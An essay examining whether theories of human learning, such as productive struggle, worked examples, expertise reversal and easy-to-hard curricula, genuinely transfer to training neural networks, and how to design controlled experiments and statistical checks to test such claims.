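The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out analogical arguments in two columns, following the philosopher Mary Hesse's 1966 work. The familiar case, called the source, goes on the left, and the new case, called the target, goes on the right. Horizontal relations are similarities between the columns, and vertical relations connect features within a column, for example as cause and effect.

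Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument by analogy, because many of them may be irrelevant. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would expect congruent line segments to do so.

Hesse therefore required the vertical relations in the source to be causal. She also rejected an analogy if the target turned out to lack something essential to those relations. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat by comparing heat to a fluid, whose total amount stays the same as it flows. Once they found that heat is not conserved, the analogy no longer met Hesse's standard.

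The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, also put relations ahead of surface features. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something; their shapes don't matter. She argued that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. Her theory describes how people interpret analogies, but an analogy can match closely and still support a bad conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support life. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the added similarity is that it is colder, which makes life less likely.

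In 2010 the philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two conditions for a good argument by analogy. The shared features must be clearly connected to the conclusion in the source (here, human learning), and no critical difference may break that connection in the target (machine learning). A claim that a teaching method transfers to networks therefore needs an explanation of why the method works on pupils. The fact that networks have "neurons" and learn from "examples" supports the claim only if that explanation depends on these resemblances.

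### From an analogy to a prediction

Bartha's conditions suggest three steps for testing a transfer claim:

1. Name the property of human learners that makes the method work.
2. Check whether the network has that property at the relevant stage of training.
3. Derive a prediction that a plainer explanation does not make.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the second and third steps can reveal. In this method, a model first attempts each problem alone. On the next pass through the data, the program reveals a little more of the reference solution if every attempt at the problem failed, and less if any succeeded. When the model succeeds with a hint after failing without one, it trains on the successful answer with the hint removed. The researchers justify this partly by studies in which struggling first prepared people to make better use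 of later guidance.

The property in question is that failing changes the learner in a useful way. But in group-based reinforcement learning, the weights don't change when all attempts in a group fail equally. Those failures can affect the next attempt only through the prompt, which may include feedback on them.

Phan and colleagues also supply a plainer explanation. Let p be the chance of solving a problem without a hint, and s the chance with one after every unaided attempt has failed. With K unaided attempts and K_g attempts with the hint, the chance of at least one success is

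1 − (1 − p)^K × (1 − s)^K_g

If all the attempts were unaided, the chance of finding a solution would be 1 − (1 − p)^(K + K_g). Hints therefore raise the chance whenever s is greater than p. With eight attempts of each kind, p = 0.01 and s = 0.3, the chance is 95%, compared with 15% for sixteen unaided attempts.

This explanation doesn't require struggle to be productive. To test whether struggle is productive, a researcher could give three copies of the model the same hints and the same number of hinted attempts. One copy would also see its own failed attempt in the prompt, another would see a failed attempt by a different model, and the third would see neither. If the model's own failure helped no more than another model's, any benefit would come from seeing a wrong answer.

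### Comparisons that rule out other explanations

A prediction is useful only if the experiment can distinguish the theory's explanation from rival explanations. The comparisons below cover the most common rivals for a method that orders or selects examples.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random order with the same pacing | Training on a small, growing pool helps, whatever is in it |
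| Reversed order | Any sorted order helps |
| The same selected data, shuffled | Leaving out bad data helps |
| Equal computation, including the cost of scoring | Extra computation helps |
| An equally tuned baseline | Better settings, such as the learning rate, help |
| Several model sizes | The effect exists only in small models |
| The human-derived part removed or replaced | The rest of the procedure is enough |

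Developers can easily underestimate how much compute scoring takes. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and reading the token without training takes about two. If a model as large as the one in training scores the whole dataset once, scoring adds about a third to the compute, so the baseline should get about a third more training. A developer who reuses the scores for ten models can count a tenth of the scoring compute toward each, but should say so.

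The last comparison in the table tests the transfer claim most directly. Suppose a curriculum sorts text by the age at which children learn the words. A researcher could shuffle the ages among the words and sort the text again. The new order would still group texts with similar vocabulary. If it worked as well as the original order, the information about when children learn words would have contributed nothing.

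### The best of many tries

Even a well-controlled comparison can mislead if the researcher tries many versions of a method and reports the best. Suppose that someone tries 180 schedules, none of which has any real effect, and runs each three times. Repeated runs of the same schedule vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The average of three runs then has a standard deviation of

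0.3 / √3 = 0.17

The highest of 180 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 180 useless schedules will therefore seem to gain about half a point (2.7 × 0.17). The table gives the expected gain for other numbers of schedules.

| Schedules tried | One run each | Three runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
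| 20 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 180 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

An ordinary significance test on each schedule doesn't solve the problem. At the 5% level, about nine of the 180 would pass by chance.

The baseline therefore needs the same number of tries. If the researcher also runs ordinary training in 180 sets of three, the best set will score about half a point above the ordinary-training average too, and the two best scores will typically differ by only about a tenth of a point. Wu and colleagues gave their baseline a comparable number of tries for this reason.

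A remedy that takes less compute is to choose the best schedule and then run it again with new random seeds, on test questions that weren't used to choose it. If the schedule's half-point lead came from luck, it will, on average, disappear in the new runs. With ten new runs each of the schedule and the baseline, the difference has a standard error of 0.13 points.

The number of tries should include the ones that never appear in a paper. Testing five difficulty scores in two directions on two datasets gives 20 chances to find a good result, even if the researcher thinks of it as one experiment.

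### Worked examples and expertise

The worked-example effect is a good candidate for a full test because its explanation is specific and makes an unusual prediction about who should benefit. A worked example shows a problem with every step of its solution. Beginners often learn more from studying such examples than from solving the same problems. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations.

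The benefit of worked examples can disappear or turn into a disadvantage as learners gain knowledge, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. The table gives results from a review, *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007). The numbers are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that learners did better with worked examples than with solving problems or exploring.

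| Task | Less knowledgeable learners | More knowledgeable learners |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate geometry | 1.20 | −0.36 |
| Using a database program | 0.91 | −0.31 |
| Writing programs for relay circuits | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Writing equations for relay circuits | 0.69 | −0.33 |

The studies were small, with 15 to 24 people at each level of knowledge. A result of −0.36 from 21 people has a standard error of about 0.44, so on its own it doesn't show that examples harmed anyone. The fall from the first column to the second is more convincing because it recurs. In the relay-circuit studies, the same trainees took part before and after intensive training, so differences between groups can't explain the fall.

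Kalyuga explains both halves of the effect in terms of working memory. A beginner without a method for a problem has to search for one by trial and error, which uses up working memory and leaves little for learning. A worked example substitutes for the missing knowledge. An expert already has that knowledge and must reconcile it with the example, which also uses working memory.

Researchers disagree about how learners should use the examples. Phan and colleagues cite earlier research to argue that the benefit depends on active engagement, such as explaining the steps to oneself. But Barbieri and colleagues found a smaller benefit when examples came with prompts to self-explain. The prompts may be a poor way to produce good explanations, but the result is a reason to check the evidence on pupils before basing a training method on this idea.

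### Imitation before practice

The counterpart in machine learning is supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the effect transfers, weak models should gain the most from fine-tuning on solutions before reinforcement learning, and strong models should gain nothing or get worse.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a very similar pattern. They trained four models on mathematics problems with images, using imitation, practice or both. The table shows differences in average accuracy, in percentage points, when the practice used DAPO.

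| Accuracy before training | Imitation alone minus practice alone | Gain from imitating before practice |
|---|---|---|
| 30.3% | +2.0 | +7.0 |
| 39.1% | +0.7 | +3.6 |
| 41.5% | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| 48.9% | −2.4 | −0.1 |

The weakest model learned more from examples, and the strongest learned more from practice. The pattern was less regular with GRPO. From the weakest model to the strongest, the gains from imitating first were 3.3, 4.5, 3.4 and 1.0 points.

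This may not be expertise reversal. Two models generated the worked solutions, and one of them was apparently the strongest of the four students, so that student was training partly on its own output and had less to gain. The models that did both kinds of training also had more training in total.

Yu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: a weak model fails nearly every attempt, so it gets no useful reward signal until imitation makes some attempts succeed. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, likewise calls imitation essential when a model cannot produce enough correct attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that imitation teaches the form of a task, and describes a search agent that had to learn from examples before its output was well-formed enough to grade.

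The missing signal may not explain all of the results. DAPO fills its batches with problems that have both successes and failures, so a weak model should need imitation less with DAPO than with GRPO. But the weakest model gained 7.0 points from imitation with DAPO and 3.3 with GRPO. This may be because many of its successes were lucky guesses, which produce a signal without teaching much.

Other studies contradict the prediction that beginners gain most. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) reports that a model with 3 billion weights collapsed after imitating expert solutions, while a model with 7 billion did not. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model with extra pretraining in the subject gained more from imitating solutions before practice than the same model without the extra pretraining. The second study deliberately used poor supervision,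 with scarce problems or unreliable rewards, so its result may not hold for ordinary training.

The kind of solution also matters. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, cites evidence that short worked solutions help weaker models more than stronger ones. This could explain the collapse of the 3-billion-weight model, if the expert solutions were too long or too different from its own. A fair test must therefore use solutions that the weak model can learn from.

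### A full test

To separate expertise from other differences between models, a researcher could start with one model and save copies of it at four points during extra training in a subject. This copies the design of the relay-circuit studies, because the learner's knowledge changes and little else does. Repeating the experiment at three model sizes would show whether the result depends on size. Each saved copy would then train in five ways:

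- **Practice only.** The model learns by reinforcement learning throughout.
- **Worked solutions, then practice.** This is the method under test.
- **Final answers, then practice.** The model imitates answers without steps, which tests whether any extra supervised training helps.
- **Mismatched solutions, then practice.** The steps have the right format but belong to other problems, which tests whether the model only needs to learn the form.
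- **Practice, then worked solutions.** This reverses the order.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* already provides some evidence on the third version. Imitating answers without the reasoning steps failed to prepare models for practice, even with the same amount of computation. The steps evidently contribute something, though that could still be the habit of writing out steps.

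All five versions should use the same total computation, including the computation used to write the solutions, and the researcher should try the same number of settings for each. The amount of imitation is one of those settings. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) reports that agents learning to navigate screens ended with higher rewards when they started reinforcement learning after one pass of imitation than when they started after more.

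Models should be tested on new problems at the end of training rather than after the imitation stage. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) compared imitating varied solutions with repeatedly imitating fewer solutions. Imitating varied solutions led to a score about 5% lower before reinforcement learning but 5.94% higher after it.

The main result is a difference between differences. Let W be the score after worked solutions and practice, and P the score after practice alone:

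interaction = (W − P for the weakest copy) − (W − P for the strongest copy)

If the theory transfers, the interaction should be positive. The interaction combines four averages, so it is noisier than a difference between two. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and each average uses five runs, the interaction has a standard error of 0.27 points.

A positive interaction is necessary, but a ceiling effect could also produce one. A model that already solves 95% of the problems can gain at most five percentage points. The test problems should therefore leave the strongest copy plenty of room to improve. It would be more informative if worked solutions lowered that copy's score than if they only helped it less.

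The theory faces a difficulty before any training starts because its explanation depends on a small working memory, which a network lacks. Under Bartha's second condition, this difference is critical. The pattern might still appear in networks for another reason, so the experiment needs comparisons for which the two explanations predict different results.

| Change to the experiment | If working memory explains the effect | If the plainer explanations are right |
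|---|---|---|
| Many more attempts per problem for the weak copy | Worked solutions keep their lead, because search itself hinders learning | The lead shrinks, because practice now gives a signal |
| The strong copy imitates its own correct solutions | Its score falls, because the solutions repeat what it knows | Its score hardly changes |
| The network can attend to less of the preceding text | Worked solutions help beginners more | There is no reason to expect this |

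The extra attempts can greatly change the signal without changing what the model knows. If the weak copy solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of containing both a success and a failure. With 128 attempts, the chance is 92%. The extra attempts break the rule of equal computation, but this is acceptable here because the comparison tests what causes the effect, not which method a developer should use.

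The explanation in the second row depends on the size of the updates. A model assigns high probability to the tokens in its own solutions, so training on them changes the weights very little. Solutions in an unfamiliar style change the weights more and may overwrite behavior that worked. If strong models get worse only when trained on unfamiliar solutions, redundancy does not explain the decline.

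The researcher should state in advance which results would count against the transfer. It would be evidence against any version of the claim if weak copies gained no more than strong ones, or if final answers or mismatched steps worked as well as proper solutions. If the interaction appeared but every row of the table favoured the plainer explanation, developers could still use worked solutions for weak models, but the finding about pupils would not justify this.

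### Testing people and networks together

Researchers usually take the human result from old studies and run new experiments only on machines. In a paired experiment, people and networks do matching tasks under matching conditions, so if their results differ, the materials or scoring are less likely to be the reason.

Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2025) give a good example in *Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks*. Each of 200 people saw a cloud of moving coloured dots and pressed one of two keys. The right key depended on the combination of colour and direction, so that, for instance, yellow dots moving up or blue dots moving down required one key and the other two combinations required the other. The difficulty depended on how many dots moved in the same direction. For each training order, the researchers also trained 10,000 very small networks, with four units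 in the middle layer, on an abstract version of the task.

Each learner trained on one of four versions of the task: easy to hard, always hard, random order, or a deliberately bad order that began with half of the combinations and gradually moved to the other half. All learners then took the same hard test. The table shows the share who scored above 65%.

| Training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
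| Easy to hard | 60% | 11.5% |
| Random order | 40% | 1.1% |
| Always hard | 30% | 0% |
| Bad order | 16% | 0% |

Both networks and people learned best in easy-to-hard order. This order beat random order with the same mixture of difficulties, so variety alone does not explain the benefit. The researchers designed the bad order to disrupt the networks and correctly predicted that it would hurt people too. A correct prediction is stronger evidence than a resemblance found afterwards, especially as earlier work had found that people benefit from blocked practice. In the gardening game people had to keep two rules apart, while in this task they had to combine colour and direction into one.

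The match has limits, some of which matter for applying it. The networks that started with hard or random training caught up after much longer training on hard examples. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that easy-to-hard order helped small networks but not deep ones, which are the kind developers use. There was also no hard-to-easy group, so part of the advantage may come from finishing on trials as difficult as the test. Strittmatter and colleagues say they cannot explain why either kind of learner behaved as it did, and the similar results don't establish that the cause was the same.

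Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, draw two warnings from animal psychologists' long experience of comparing very different learners. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to unconscious cues from his owner. Dogs failed a test of whether they could keep track of a hidden object, and researchers concluded that they lacked the ability, but later work showed that the container used to move the object had distracted them.

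Tests of transfer can mislead whether they succeed or fail. If a curriculum works because it postpones mislabelled images, the improvement is real but the learning theory doesn't explain it. If a curriculum based on children's vocabulary fails after placing computer code among the easiest texts, the fault may lie in how the researcher translated the theory. Researchers who report a negative result should therefore check that the difficulty score measures what it is meant to.

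Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that more ambitious claims need stronger evidence. Researchers who use a language model to label text need to show only that the labels are accurate, but claiming that a model works like a human mind requires evidence about its internal processes. In one study Lin cites, GPT-4's accuracy on a false-belief test fell from 97.5% to zero when an object was placed on a box instead of in it. Likewise, showing that a curriculum improves a model requires a fair baseline, and showing that it does so for the same reason it helps children also requires an experiment that changes the proposed cause.

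### Why weak transfers persist

Failed attempts to transfer a theory are less likely to be published. Suppose 20 teams independently test a borrowed idea that has no effect, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one team gets a false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only the successful teams publish, readers will see support for the idea and none of the evidence against it. The BabyLM competition is useful partly because it reports on all its entries together, including the many curricula that did not help.

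Weak baselines produce false successes too. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised papers that credit a new idea with gains that came from something else, such as better tuning. They pointed to a study of language models in which older designs, once carefully tuned, outperformed newer and more elaborate ones. Researchers tend to spend more time tuning their own method than the one they hope to beat, so they can end up with a weak baseline without intending to mislead.

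Lipton and Steinhardt, like McDermott, objected to technical terms that suggest human abilities, such as "thought vectors". An appealing name makes a method easier to remember and its explanation easier to accept.

An established analogy can also influence which experiments people run. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the spectrum for harmonic patterns. Quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that researchers may never correct a misleading analogy if they keep producing data that fit it. Researchers who expect curricula to work may treat each failure as a sign that they have not yet found the right difficulty score.

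### The reply that it only has to work

Many developers would say that they use human learning only as inspiration, which needs no justification if the method works. They are right about the method itself. When Benjamin Franklin suspected that pointed rods would attract lightning, he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." The list gave him a reason to try, and the experiment could show whether he was right even if the list was a poor argument.

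A method that works on one model may not work on the next, and knowing why it worked helps predict where it will fail. In Phan and colleagues' method, the probability formula implies that hints stop being useful for finding solutions once the model does as well without them. Under the formula, failing first has no special value, so a developer could save computation by skipping the unaided attempts on problems that are almost certainly too hard. If the method worked because of productive struggle instead, skipping those attempts would remove its most valuable part.

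The reply also doesn't settle how closely developers should follow research on teaching when they choose what to try next. A new finding about pupils would be a promising lead if a few borrowed methods succeeded for the reasons educators gave. But if those methods worked because they cleaned the data or strengthened the reward signal, developers would probably do better to look for those effects directly.
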